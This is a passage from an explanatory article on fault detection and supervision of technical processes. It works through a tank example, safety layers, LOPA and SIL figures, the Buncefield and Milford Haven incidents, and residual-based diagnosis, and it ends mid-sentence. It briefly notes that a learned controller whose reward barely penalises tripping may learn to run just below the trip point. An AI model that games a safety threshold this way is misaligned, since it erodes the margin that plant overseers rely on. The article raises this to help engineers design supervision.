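# Fault detection and supervision of technical processes, and how learned controllers can be supervised

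## What the field studies and the terms it uses

Fault detection and supervision is the branch of control engineering that deals with finding faults in running machines, vehicles and plants, and acting on them before they cause damage or injury. The need is greatest where safety is at stake. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Isermann, 2004) lists aircraft, trains, cars, power plants and chemical plants as examples. The field developed around controllers that engineers designed by hand, and how its methods carry over to controllers learned from data is still unsettled.

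### The feedback loop

Most automatic control works by feedback. In a tank of liquid, for example, a sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with the desired level and computes how far to open the inlet valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Engineers call the tank the process. Its level changes in response to the valve, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Because the loop works from measurements, it corrects for unplanned events, such as a customer downstream drawing more liquid than usual.

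A simple model describes this tank. Let x be the deviation of the level from its desired value in centimetres, u the deviation of the valve from its normal opening in percentage points, and y the level deviation that the sensor reports. With one sample a second, numbered k:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.5 u(k) − leak

y(k) = x(k) + sensor bias + noise

The leak is the level lost each second through a hole, and the sensor bias is a constant offset in the reading. Both are zero in a healthy tank. The noise represents small random measurement errors. The factor 0.9 means that a deviation left alone shrinks by a tenth every second, and the factor 0.5 means that opening the valve one extra point adds half a centimetre to the level in the next second. If the valve stays one point too far open, the level settles 5 cm too high. The upper limit is x = 20, which the level would eventually reach if the valve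 were held 4 points too far open.

A simple conventional controller for the tank is u(k) = −0.8 y(k), which closes the valve by 0.8 points for every centimetre of excess level. With a healthy sensor and no leak, substituting this rule into the model gives x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k), apart from noise, so any deviation halves every second.

### What can go wrong in each part

Sensors can read too low or too high, drift, freeze at one value or stop working. A valve can stick, or pass less liquid than the controller commanded. The process can leak, or a pipe can block. The controller's computer can crash or run the wrong program. Isermann's list of what a diagnosis should cover includes actuators, process components and sensors but not the controller, an omission with a long history in the field.

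Isermann also sorts faults by how they develop: abruptly, as a slow drift (an incipient fault), or on and off. Faults also differ in how they enter the equations. A sensor offset is additive because it adds a fixed amount to the reading, whatever the state of the tank. A half-blocked valve is multiplicative because it changes the factor 0.5 in the model to 0.25. It has no effect until the controller moves the valve from its normal opening. The loop then still works, but a deviation shrinks by 30 per cent a second instead of 50.

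Feedback makes some faults harder to notice. Suppose the level sensor suddenly reads 5 cm low. The first false reading is −5 cm, so the controller opens the valve by 4 points. The real level rises 2 cm in the next second, then reaches 3 cm, then 3.5 cm, and settles 4 cm too high. Meanwhile, the reading recovers to −1 cm, so the tank appears to be under good control. The controller has worked as designed, but most of the error is now in the real level, where the display doesn't show it. An offset of −25 cm would bring the real level to the 20 cm limit while the display showed −5 cm.

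### The vocabulary

Researchers used these terms inconsistently for years, which made their results hard to compare. The field's technical committee at the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) therefore worked out common definitions. Isermann and Ballé published them in 1997, and IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* reproduces them. The table applies ten of these definitions to the tank's level sensor.

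| Term | Meaning | The level sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An unpermitted deviation of a property or parameter from its acceptable condition | The sensor reads 5 cm low |
| Malfunction | An intermittent irregularity in doing the desired job | A loose wire interrupts the reading for a few seconds at a time |
| Failure | A permanent interruption of the ability to do the required job | The sensor goes dead and stays dead |
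| Fault detection | Determining that a fault is present, and since when | Something in the loop has been wrong since 14:05 |
| Fault isolation | Determining the kind, place and time of the fault | The trouble is an offset, and it is in the level sensor |
| Fault identification | Determining the size of the fault and how it changes over time | The offset is 5 cm, came all at once and has stayed constant |
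| Fault diagnosis | Determining kind, size, place and time | The level sensor has read a constant 5 cm low since 14:05 |
| Monitoring | Following the condition of the system continuously and indicating anomalies | A computer logs level and valve every second and alerts the operator |
| Supervision | Monitoring, plus action to keep the system operating when faults occur | The computer adds 5 cm to each reading until a technician replaces the sensor |
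| Protection | Means of suppressing dangerous behaviour or avoiding its consequences | A separate float switch shuts the inlet when the liquid nears the limit |

A process can keep running with a fault. The sensor that reads low still delivers a number every second, and the tank still holds a steady level. Isermann describes a fault as a state that may lead to a malfunction or a failure, and most of the field's practical value lies in the time before either occurs. Older texts use "failure" where the committee would now use "fault", so their titles can mislead.

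The gap between detection and isolation is wider than the definitions suggest, and the tank shows why. Replace x in the model by the reading minus a constant bias, leave out the noise, and the result is

y(k+1) = 0.9 y(k) + 0.5 u(k) − leak + 0.1 × bias

A bias of −5 cm therefore has the same effect on later readings as a leak of 0.5 cm a second. Under the controller above, both end with a reading of −1 and the valve 0.8 points too far open. The records differ only at the start, where the faulty sensor produces a sudden jump and the leak a gradual fall. If the sensor drifts instead of jumping, that difference disappears too, and the drift resembles a slowly growing leak. An engineer who has only these readings can tell that there is a fault, but not whether it is a sensor fault or a leak.

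The two faults need different responses. The real level is 1 cm too low with the leak but 4 cm too high with the bad sensor. If an operator mistakes the bad sensor for a leak and opens the valve further to bring the reading back to zero, the level will rise to 5 cm too high. The usual remedy is to add another measurement, such as a flow meter on the inlet or a second level sensor. Isermann writes that the chances of telling faults apart improve greatly with more signals.

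Supervision aims to keep the process running acceptably, while protection aims to prevent harm, even if that means losing production. Usage has not fully settled. *Diagnostic et commande à tolérance de fautes 1* (Puig and Simani, 2024) treats the committee's terms as work in progress and includes detection in diagnosis, whereas the committee's own list has diagnosis follow detection.

### From limit checks to models

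The classical method, limit checking, compares a measured value with a fixed tolerance and raises an alarm or triggers an automatic countermeasure when the value goes outside it. Isermann describes limit checks as simple and reliable, which is why they remain useful. But they react only after a value has changed a good deal, through either a large sudden fault or a small one that has grown for a long time, and they seldom reveal the cause. On the tank, if the sensor read 5 cm low, an alarm set at a reading of 20 would sound at a real level of 25. The settled reading of −1 would never trigger the alarm.

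Work on a better method began in the early 1970s, much of it in aerospace. Beard's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), partly funded by NASA, started from the shortcomings of spare parts. A spare sits idle until it is needed, it gives little protection when the behaviour of the whole system changes, and the system still has to detect the broken part in time. Beard gave the example of a spacecraft that measures its rotation with three gyroscopes at right angles. A fourth gyroscope mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, while mounting it at an angle to all three lets it make up for the loss of any one of them but requires more computation.

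Beard located the broken part with a detection filter, a model that runs alongside the system and produces error signals whose direction identifies the faulty component. He proved that such a filter can be built for any single failure or change in the part of the system that the measurements reveal. When the sensors measure the complete state, one filter can provide information on every actuator failure, sensor failure and change in dynamics. Beard assumed that the system was linear, that its behaviour changed slowly or in steps, and that the computer processing the data was completely reliable. Jones, in the same department, developed the approach further in *Failure detection in linear systems* (1973).

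Others soon applied related ideas to industrial equipment. Puig and Simani's history includes fault detection in jet engines in 1971, leak detection by correlating signals in 1976, and the first book on model-based methods, applied to chemical processes, in 1978. These methods share analytical redundancy, in which a mathematical model replaces a second sensor as the source of a second value for a quantity. The difference between the measured value and the model's value, called the residual, serves as the indicator of a fault. This saves hardware, but the model is never exact, so a mismatch between model and plant can look like a fault. Puig and Simani regard this as the central difficulty of the approach.

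According to Puig's *Welcome Message from the TC6.4 Chair 2023–2026*, Rolf Isermann, a control engineer at Darmstadt, set up the IFAC technical committee known as SAFEPROCESS at the end of the 1980s to meet a growing need for a forum on the safety of control systems. The book that Puig edited with Simani gives a different chronology, with a steering committee in 1991 that became a technical committee in 1993. The two accounts may count from different starting points. The first symposium was held in Baden-Baden from 10 to 13 September 1991. Its proceedings, *Fault Detection, Supervision and Safety for Technical Processes 1991*, edited by Freyermuth and Isermann, include plenary papers on aircraft and nuclear power stations. According to UNAM's *7th Safeprocess*, the symposium was then held every three years, in Helsinki, Hull, Budapest, Washington, Beijing and, in 2009, Barcelona.

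The thirteenth symposium, in Delft in the summer of 2027, has the theme "AI for Safety". IFAC's *Welcome to SAFEPROCESS 2027* explains this as the study of how artificial intelligence can help keep complex systems trustworthy and running without interruption. The keyword list from IFAC (2026) includes fault detection by machine learning, deep learning and large language models. It also includes "Safe learning", but the emphasis is on AI as a tool for supervision, which is a different problem from supervising a plant whose controller was itself produced by machine learning.

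### Learned controllers

A controller, in the general sense, is a rule that maps measurements, and usually a target value, to an action. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy. In a learned controller, machine learning produces the rule, or the process model it is based on, from data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of obtaining learned controllers.

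The approach closest to traditional engineering is to learn only the process model. For the tank, this could mean estimating the factors 0.9 and 0.5 from a log of levels and valve positions. For a more complicated process, the model might be a neural network. The engineer then uses the model in a conventional design method. This is often model predictive control, which at each step computes the best sequence of future actions and applies only the first. If the engineer can bound the learned model's error, the design can leave a margin for it, and some guarantees still hold.

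Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, which for the tank might subtract a little for every centimetre of deviation and a great deal for an overflow. The algorithm then tries out valve movements, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that bring more reward over time. Schoellig and colleagues use the example of a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it. During training, the algorithm picks some actions at random to discover better ones, and its performance fluctuates before the pole stays up. Versions that build no model of the process need very large amounts of data and, in the tutorial's comparison of methods, offer no guarantee of their own. A heavy penalty for overflow encourages the policy to avoid it but doesn't rule it out, so designers often add a safety filter, which alters an unsafe action as little as possible before it reaches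 the actuator.

In imitation learning, the data are examples of an expert at work, each pairing a situation with the action the expert took. The expert may be a human operator or another controller, such as a predictive controller that needs too much computing time for the job. A neural network trained on that controller's decisions can give nearly the same answers much faster. Because the match is not exact, the network may break the 20 cm limit in some situations even if the original controller respects it.

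The definition has borderline cases. A learning algorithm can tune the single gain of 0.8 in the tank's controller without changing the controller's form, and an engineer can then analyse the result like any other controller of that form. In a pole-balancing example by Schoellig and colleagues, an algorithm found a nearly optimal gain after five iterations. Control engineers have long used data to estimate models and build controllers that adapt, but according to the tutorial, learned components are now larger and more opaque, which makes them harder to verify.

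Supervision was designed for controllers whose behaviour engineers could analyse. For the rule u = −0.8 y, a few lines of algebra show that deviations halve every second, that the loop would stay stable for any gain between 0 and 3.8, and that a sensor reading 5 cm low will leave the tank 4 cm too full. From such results, the designer of a supervisory layer can work out what normal operation looks like, how each fault will show itself and how much time there is to act. For a neural network with thousands of parameters there is usually no comparable calculation, and the network may respond sensibly to every situation in its training data but badly to a sensor fault that the data never contained. Beard and Isermann could rule out the controller as a source of faults, but a learned controller is one more part that can go wrong. How much of the existing supervision methods still works in that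 case, and how much engineers must replace, is an open question.

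## Listing the hazards and choosing the supervisory layers

Supervision starts with a list of what can go wrong in the plant and what each fault would lead to. Engineers usually compile it in two ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the parts one at a time and record how each could fail and how the plant would respond. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

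Suppose the tank has an alarm that sounds when the level sensor reads 10 cm too high, and a float switch at 15 cm that closes a separate shut-off valve on the inlet. The switch and valve form the safety trip, a protection system that works independently of the controller. A short analysis of the tank's parts might look like this.

| Fault | Effect on the real level | What can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
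| Control valve creeps open by one point every ten minutes | Rises 1 cm every ten minutes and reaches the 20 cm limit after 200 minutes | Alarm and operator |
| Control valve jams 5 points too far open | Passes 10 cm after 5 seconds and 20 cm after 16 | Safety trip |
| Level sensor reads 5 cm low | Settles 4 cm too high | Diagnosis, then a corrected reading |
| Level sensor reads 25 cm low | Climbs to the limit while the display shows −5 | Safety trip |
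| Tank leaks 0.5 cm a second | Settles 1 cm too low, and liquid escapes | Diagnosis and operator |
| Controller commands far too large an opening | Rises as fast as with a jammed valve | Safety trip |

The valve needs one supervisory layer for creeping open and a different one for jamming. When it creeps open, the controller compensates for four-fifths of the error, and the operator has 100 minutes between the alarm and the limit. When it jams, the controller can do nothing, and the operator has 11 seconds.

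Feedback complicates the analysis because the effect of a fault travels around the loop and returns to where it began. In *Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control*, Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues (2015) trace each fault from component to component, cutting the loop at one point. They then rate the severity of the effects and decide which faults the design must handle.

Engineers draw a fault tree to find accidents that need several faults, which an analysis of one fault at a time will miss. The tank overflows if something drives the level up, the operator does not stop it, and the trip fails. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that causes the accident but would not if any one of them were removed, and short cut sets deserve the most attention. In one set, the valve creeps open, the operator misses the alarm and the float switch sticks. Another has only two events, a level sensor that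 reads far too low and a float switch that sticks, because the false reading both drives the level up and keeps the alarm silent.

No method guarantees a complete list of hazards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, IEC 61511 (2003), requires the assessment to cover human error and unusual conditions such as start-up and maintenance, as well as normal running. Engineers can still misjudge the consequences of the hazards they list. Before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, they would most likely have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a limited fire and perhaps one death, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The report recommends assuming that an explosion would kill everyone within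 250 metres of the tank, except people in buildings designed to withstand it.

### The layers

Several layers divide the work of supervision and protection among themselves. The speeds in the table are rough and vary between plants.

| Layer | Input | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alarm and operator | One reading against a fixed limit, plus whatever the operator can find out | Anything from a small adjustment to a shutdown | Minutes |
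| Diagnosis | Several measurements and usually a process model | None over the plant; it reports the fault and its location | Seconds to hours, depending on the fault |
| Reconfiguration | The result of the diagnosis | Changes the controller's settings, or switches to another sensor, actuator or controller | Seconds after the diagnosis |
| Safety trip | Preferably a sensor of its own | Puts the plant in a fixed safe state | Often a few seconds or less |
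| Physical protection | The pressure or liquid itself | Relieves or contains it, for example through a relief valve or a wall around the tank | Immediate |

The supervisory layers that use the most information have the least direct control over the plant. A diagnosis program may combine a dozen signals and still only send a message, while a two-position float switch can stop the plant. Engineers arrange the layers this way because they can test a float switch thoroughly and its output is hard to misinterpret, whereas a diagnosis depends on a model that is never exact.

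A trip also stops production, and under IEC 61511 the plant must normally stay in the safe state until someone resets the system. Reconfiguration can avoid the lost production, but Blanke and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the location of the fault and sometimes its size. On the tank, a program must therefore first distinguish a sensor that reads low from a leak.

Physical protection works without electronics, but some of it, such as the wall around the tank (called a bund in the fuel industry), only limits the damage from an overflow. The IEC therefore draws the layers as rings around the process, with control and monitoring innermost, then prevention, then measures that reduce the consequences, and finally the emergency plans of the plant and the surrounding community.

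### Two other meanings of "supervisory control"

In factories and utilities, "supervisory control" usually means coordinating the whole plant. A central computer sets the targets for many individual loops, and operators watch the plant from its screens. Such a system might raise the tank's desired level before a busy afternoon and lower it at night. The individual controllers could run without it, and finding faults is not its main purpose, even if the alarms appear on the same screens.

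Control theorists know the term "supervisory control" from the work of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham in the 1980s. Their theory describes a plant by its sequence of events, such as "inlet opens" or "tank full". A supervisor can block some of these events but not others, and an algorithm constructs a supervisor that keeps the plant within a written specification while blocking as little as possible. For the tank, the supervisor would block "inlet opens" whenever the tank is full. It cannot force an event to happen, whereas a safety trip must force the shut-off valve to close.

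### How reliable the trip must be

Once engineers have assigned the faults to layers, they need to know how reliable each layer has to be. A common method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The engineer estimates how often a dangerous situation begins, multiplies that frequency by the probability that each successive layer fails to stop it, and compares the result with a tolerable rate. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that, after Buncefield, a British task group of industry and regulators suggested LOPA to make assessments at fuel sites more consistent.

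Suppose that the tank's control loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, that the failures are slow ones like the creeping valve, and that the operator misses 1 alarm in 10. The owner is prepared to accept 0.00005 overflows a year, which is one in 20,000 years. If p is the probability that the trip fails when the tank needs it, then

0.1 × 0.1 × p = 0.00005, so p = 0.005

The trip may fail on 1 demand in 200. A demand is an occasion when the trip has to act, and the tank produces 0.01 demands a year.

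The tolerable rate is a judgement about how much risk people should bear. In HSE's risk matrix for fuel sites, a scenario that would kill even one person, and has a frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If every overflow of the tank were fatal, a rate of 0.00005 a year (1 in 20,000) would lie in that band, and the company would have to show that further measures were not worth their cost.

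IEC 61511 groups trips into safety integrity levels (SIL) by the reliability they need. A SIL 1 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, SIL 2 by 100 to 1,000, SIL 3 by 1,000 to 10,000, and SIL 4 by 10,000 to 100,000. The tank needs a factor of 200, so it needs a SIL 2 trip. HSE's benchmark for large petrol tanks in Britain is a fully automatic overfill trip at SIL 1, but the level a particular tank needs depends on its own figures.

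Much of a trip's reliability comes from testing. A float switch can stick unnoticed because it acts only when the level rises. Suppose the whole trip develops such a hidden fault 0.01 times a year and a technician tests it once a year. A hidden fault then lasts half a year on average, so the trip is out of order for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, which just meets the tank's requirement. This calculation assumes that every test finds the fault and leaves the trip working.

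Suppose a learned controller replaces the rule u = −0.8 y and drives the level towards the limit once a year instead of once in ten years. The trip must then fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The technician would have to test the same equipment every five weeks, or the owner would have to install duplicate switches and valves.

The trip must meet a stricter requirement if the learned controller opens the valve suddenly. The operator then has only 11 seconds to respond and no longer counts as a layer, so the trip can be allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 20,000. That is SIL 4, which IEC tells designers to avoid where reasonably practicable because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. It advises them to consider changing the process or adding layers instead. A mechanical stop that kept the tank's valve from opening more than 3 points beyond normal would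 help considerably, since the level would then settle no higher than 15 cm.

### Why the controller need not be trusted

The only fact about the controller used in the LOPA calculation is how often it creates a dangerous situation. An engineer can therefore put a neural network in the loop without proving anything about the network, provided that the assumed rate is pessimistic enough and the trip works independently.

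IEC 61511 already limits how reliable anyone can assume an ordinary control system to be. If the system does not itself meet the standard, its assumed rate of dangerous failures cannot be below 0.00001 per hour, or about 0.09 per year, so the tank's figure of 0.1 is just permissible. If the system also serves as a protection layer, for instance by generating the alarm, the risk reduction claimed for it must be less than a factor of 10. Both limits are at the edge of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, so nobody can claim even that level for equipment built outside the standard. The factor of exactly 10 claimed for the tank's operator would be slightly too high if the alarm ran on the control computer.

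These rules come from the 2003 edition, which was replaced in 2016. The later IEC edition 2.1 still has clauses on the control system as a protection layer and on common causes of failure. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, the ceiling of 10 remains, and engineers may claim at most two such items in one LOPA scenario.

The limit on failure rates keeps engineers from being too optimistic about a controller they understand. It is not evidence that a learned controller fails as rarely as 0.09 times a year, and a new one has no operating record to estimate its rate from. The practical course is to assume a high failure rate and count the actual demands on the trip. IEC requires plants to compare this count with the number assumed in the design. For a learned controller, the count needs to restart after retraining because the old record is for a different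 controller. Training can also increase the number of demands, because if the simulator includes the trip and the reward barely penalises tripping, the controller may learn to run just below the trip point.

In the standard, independence means that neither a failure of the control functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the trip. The two systems may exchange information and even share a device, but if a failure of that device would both upset the control and disable the trip, an analysis must first confirm that the overall risk is acceptable. According to the IEC, designers most often consider sharing sensors and valves. The tank has a separate shut-off valve because a trip that relied on the control valve could not stop the flow if that valve jammed.

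An independent trip protects only against the hazards on the list. The float switch prevents an overflow, but it doesn't stop the learned controller from running the tank dry and damaging a pump downstream. An analyst can work through the limited set of mistakes a conventional controller can make, but with a neural network it is safer to assume that it may command any valve position at any time and to ask which harms could follow. Frequent trips are also expensive, so designers often add a fallback controller that takes over before a trip is needed.

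### When layers share a sensor

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure violates this assumption because one cause, such as a fault in a shared sensor, disables several layers at once.

Suppose that in a fifth of the tank's loop failures, or 0.02 a year, the level sensor reads far too low. The alarm uses the same sensor, so it stays silent and the operator stops none of these failures. The operator still fails to stop one in ten of the remaining 0.08 failures a year. The demand rate on the trip is then 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.028 a year instead of 0.01. If the trip fails on 1 demand in 200, the tank will overflow 0.00014 times a year, almost three times the tolerable rate.

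If the trip also takes its level from that sensor, every such sensor failure ends in an overflow. At 0.02 failures a year, the tank overflows about once in 50 years, which is 400 times the tolerable rate. Better logic or a better shut-off valve would make no difference, because the sensor failure alone is enough to cause an overflow, making it a single-member cut set in the fault tree.

A learned controller does not in principle make this weakness worse, but it can make the design more tempting because such controllers often use many sensors. If the plant's owner feeds the trip's level signal to the network, a fault in that signal can simultaneously upset the controller and prevent the trip from detecting an unsafe level.

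### Overloaded operators at Milford Haven

The factor of 10 for the operator depends on the operator having time to think. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that the operators could not respond as effectively. The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

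EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from a British association of equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The American standard ISA-18.2 gives similar figures. The operators at Milford Haven faced about 25 alarms a minute, 25 times the highest rate that EEMUA 191 classes as manageable after an upset.

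An alarm flood is also a common-cause failure, because the upset that makes the operator's help necessary also produces the alarms that hide the important one. If a flood made the tank's operator miss every second alarm, the trip could fail at most once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 200. The rate at which operators miss alarms on quiet days is therefore unsuitable for this calculation. New diagnostic software calls for the same caution, since each extra warning takes some of the same operator's attention.

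### The failed layers at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot had the same arrangement as the example tank, with one gauge for normal control and alarms and a separate switch for the trip. The COMAH Competent Authority's official report, *Buncefield*, describes how the gauge and the switch both failed on the night of 10 to 11 December 2005, while a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol.

At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising. The tank's three high-level alarms all used that gauge's reading, so none sounded. The control-room staff usually relied on the alarms and had no reason to look more closely. The independent switch should then have closed the inlet valves, but it did not operate. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents, and soon after 06:00 the vapour exploded. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, none fatally,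 and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the firm that installed the switch left the padlock off, thinking it was there to prevent tampering. After a routine test, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position in which the switch could not work, and so testing left the trip disabled.

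The gauge and the switch were separate devices with different faults, so a check for shared hardware would have found no problem. The link between them was how people looked after them. The same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, nobody had established why, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. An earlier switch on Tank 912 had been out of order for about three months in 2004 while the tank remained in use. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge was unreliable and the switch often inoperable, and that each device's failures made the site more dependent on the other. A LOPA calculation would have credited both. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

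The operators had few other ways to notice. Their single screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Its red emergency stop button had never been connected. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline that was filling the tank, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

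Even the lower flow would have filled about 9 per cent of the 6-million-litre tank in an hour, while the gauge showed no change. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, and the report concludes that this might have alerted the supervisors before the tank overfilled. The check needs a flow measurement and a simple calculation of how fast the level should rise, but no second level gauge.

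## Computing a fault indicator from a process model

Comparing a tank's measured level with its inflow is a simple case of analytical redundancy, and it might have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield. The comparison can also reveal faults that a second gauge would miss, such as a leak, because two working gauges on a leaking tank agree with each other.

Such a check exists only where there are more equations than unknowns. Blanke and colleagues look for the surplus by mapping which unknowns appear in which equations. For the example tank, two successive readings and the model give three equations, leaving out noise:

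y(k) = x(k)

y(k+1) = x(k+1)

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.5 u(k)

The only unknowns are the two real levels, so one equation is spare. Eliminating the levels turns it into an expression that should be zero in a healthy tank:

y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − 0.5 u(k)

Engineers exploit this surplus in three main ways, which Isermann lists as state observers, parity equations and parameter estimation.

### Observers

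An observer runs the model alongside the tank, feeds it the same valve commands, and corrects the estimated level x̂ a little after each reading. With a correction gain of 0.4, the tank's observer is

r(k) = y(k) − x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = 0.9 x̂(k) + 0.5 u(k) + 0.4 r(k)

where r is the residual. Ding, Li and Liu (2022), in *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems*, give the same equations with matrices in place of the numbers. They trace the method back to Beard and Jones, and still consider it the main tool for diagnosing faults in automatic control systems.

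To see how the residual responds to a fault, let e be the real level minus the estimate. Subtracting the observer from the tank model gives

e(k+1) = 0.9 e(k) − 0.4 r(k) − leak

The term 0.5 u(k) appears in both and cancels. Since r(k) = e(k) + bias + noise, the error follows

e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) − leak − 0.4 (bias + noise)

If the model is exact, the valve command cancels out, and a given fault produces the same residual whether the rule u = −0.8 y, a human operator or a neural network moves the valve. If the valve's real factor is 0.55 instead of the model's 0.5, the term 0.05 u(k) remains in the equation. Holding the valve 4 points above normal then gives a residual of 0.4 in a healthy tank. The indicator therefore depends on how the controller behaves, which matters when supervising learned controllers.

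Starting from a correct estimate and ignoring noise, two faults produce these residuals in centimetres:

| Time since the fault began | Leak of 1 cm a second | Sensor reads 5 cm high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 5 |
| 1 s | −1 | 3 |
| 2 s | −1.5 | 2 |
| 3 s | −1.75 | 1.5 |
| Eventually | −2 | 1 |

Over the first few seconds, the leak becomes easier to detect, while the sensor fault becomes harder to detect. Each correction moves the estimate towards the false reading, until the estimate is 4 cm above the real level and only 1 cm of the 5 cm error remains in the residual. If an alarm does not detect the sensor fault in the first two or three seconds, it may not detect it at all. A slow drift produces no initial jump. If the sensor takes 500 seconds to drift 5 cm, the residual rises gradually to about 1 cm.

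The gain affects all of this. The noise column in the next table gives the standard deviation of the residual when the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm.

| Gain | Final residual, leak of 1 | Time to 90% of it | Final residual, bias of 5 | Noise in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 22 s | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 4 s | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1 s | 0.5 | 1.35 |

A gain of zero produces the largest signals and the least noise, but errors in the estimate fade slowly, so an initial error of 10 cm would still be 3.5 cm after ten seconds. A zero gain also increases the effect of the wrong valve factor from 0.4 to 2, just as it increases that of the leak. On a process that is unstable by itself, such as a balanced pole, an uncorrected estimate would soon be useless. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected size of the sensor noise and the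 random disturbances to the process.

An observer needs a model of how the process changes over time and measurements from which the relevant part of the process's state can be calculated. It suits sensor and actuator faults best because these enter the equations at known places. According to Ding and Li (2023), in *A study on fault diagnosis in nonlinear dynamic systems with uncertainties*, faults in the process itself are harder to handle because their effects mix with those of model errors. Ding and Li also find no common framework for nonlinear processes, only separate methods for particular classes of them.

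### Parity relations

A parity relation uses the spare equation directly, without keeping an estimate. The simplest one for the tank is y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − 0.5 u(k). A leak of 1 makes it −1 every second, and a sensor bias of 5 makes it 5 once and 0.5 from then on. These are the same residuals the observer gives with gain 0.9, because at that gain the old estimate cancels and the new one is 0.9 y(k) + 0.5 u(k). Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* shows a formal relationship of this kind between parity relations and the Kalman filter.

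A longer window can help. Applying the model five times gives

r(k) = y(k) − 0.59 y(k−5) − 0.5 [u(k−1) + 0.9 u(k−2) + 0.81 u(k−3) + 0.73 u(k−4) + 0.66 u(k−5)]

The leak now produces residuals of −1, −1.9, −2.71, −3.44 and −4.10, and the residual then stays at −4.10. The sensor bias produces the full 5 for five seconds, then 2.05 once the oldest reading in the window is also false. The noise in the residual is 1.16 times the sensor noise, so both faults stand out from the noise more clearly than with the observer at gain 0.4. A false reading that lasts one second disappears from the residual once it has passed through the window.

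For a process with many states, the readings in a window form a vector Y = Ox + HU, where x is the unknown state at the start of the window, U contains the commands, and the matrices O and H come from the model. The engineer looks for a row of weights w with wO = 0, so that w(Y − HU) does not depend on x. For two successive tank readings, O contains 1 and 0.9, so the weights −0.9 and 1 give wO = 0. The set of all rows w with wO = 0 is the parity space, which Chow and Willsky used to describe analytical redundancy in general in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*.

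Parity relations need the same kind of model as an observer, plus a short record of readings and commands. They work best for additive faults in linear systems. Because they use raw readings, a poor choice of weights can amplify noise. They also handle multiplicative faults badly. If the tank's valve is half blocked, for example, the one-step residual is −0.25 u(k), which is zero at the valve's normal opening and has opposite signs when the valve is open more or less than that.

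### Parameter estimation

For the half-blocked valve, it makes more sense to estimate the valve's factor than to compare readings with a fixed model. The program takes the last few minutes of data and finds the values of a, b and c that minimise the sum of

[y(k+1) − a y(k) − b u(k) − c]²

In a healthy tank, the computed values of a, b and c are near 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The half-blocked valve lowers b to 0.25, and a leak moves c away from 0.

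This method needs data in which the valve moves enough. Suppose the level is at its desired value, the valve opens 2 points further, and the next reading is 0.5 cm higher instead of 1 cm. Either a half-blocked valve or a leak that lowers the level by 0.5 cm between readings would explain this. Closing the valve 2 points below normal, again from the desired level, distinguishes the two faults, because the level falls 0.5 cm with the blocked valve and 1.5 cm with the leak.

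Feedback can hide which parameter has changed, however long the record is. Under the rule u = −0.8 y, the readings follow y(k+1) = (a − 0.8 b) y(k) + c, so they determine only the combination a − 0.8 b. This combination is 0.58 both when the valve has lost a fifth of its flow (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.4) and when the valve is healthy but the tank's factor a has risen to 0.98 (0.98 − 0.8 × 0.5). To tell these cases apart, an operator has to change the desired level or add small test movements to the valve, which disrupts production somewhat.

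Parity equations suit additive faults and parameter estimation suits multiplicative ones, so engineers often combine the two methods. Isermann combined them for the electric motor that regulates an aircraft's cabin pressure, and could detect several faults of both kinds from four measurements. *Turning theory to practice in model-based FDI* describes an online estimation method that reached technology readiness level 5 in tests at Airbus. The paper presents the method as a way to support conventional practice, not replace it.

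### Separating faults from disturbances

Real processes also have disturbances that are not faults. Suppose a customer draws a varying and unmeasured amount d from the tank each second. The model becomes

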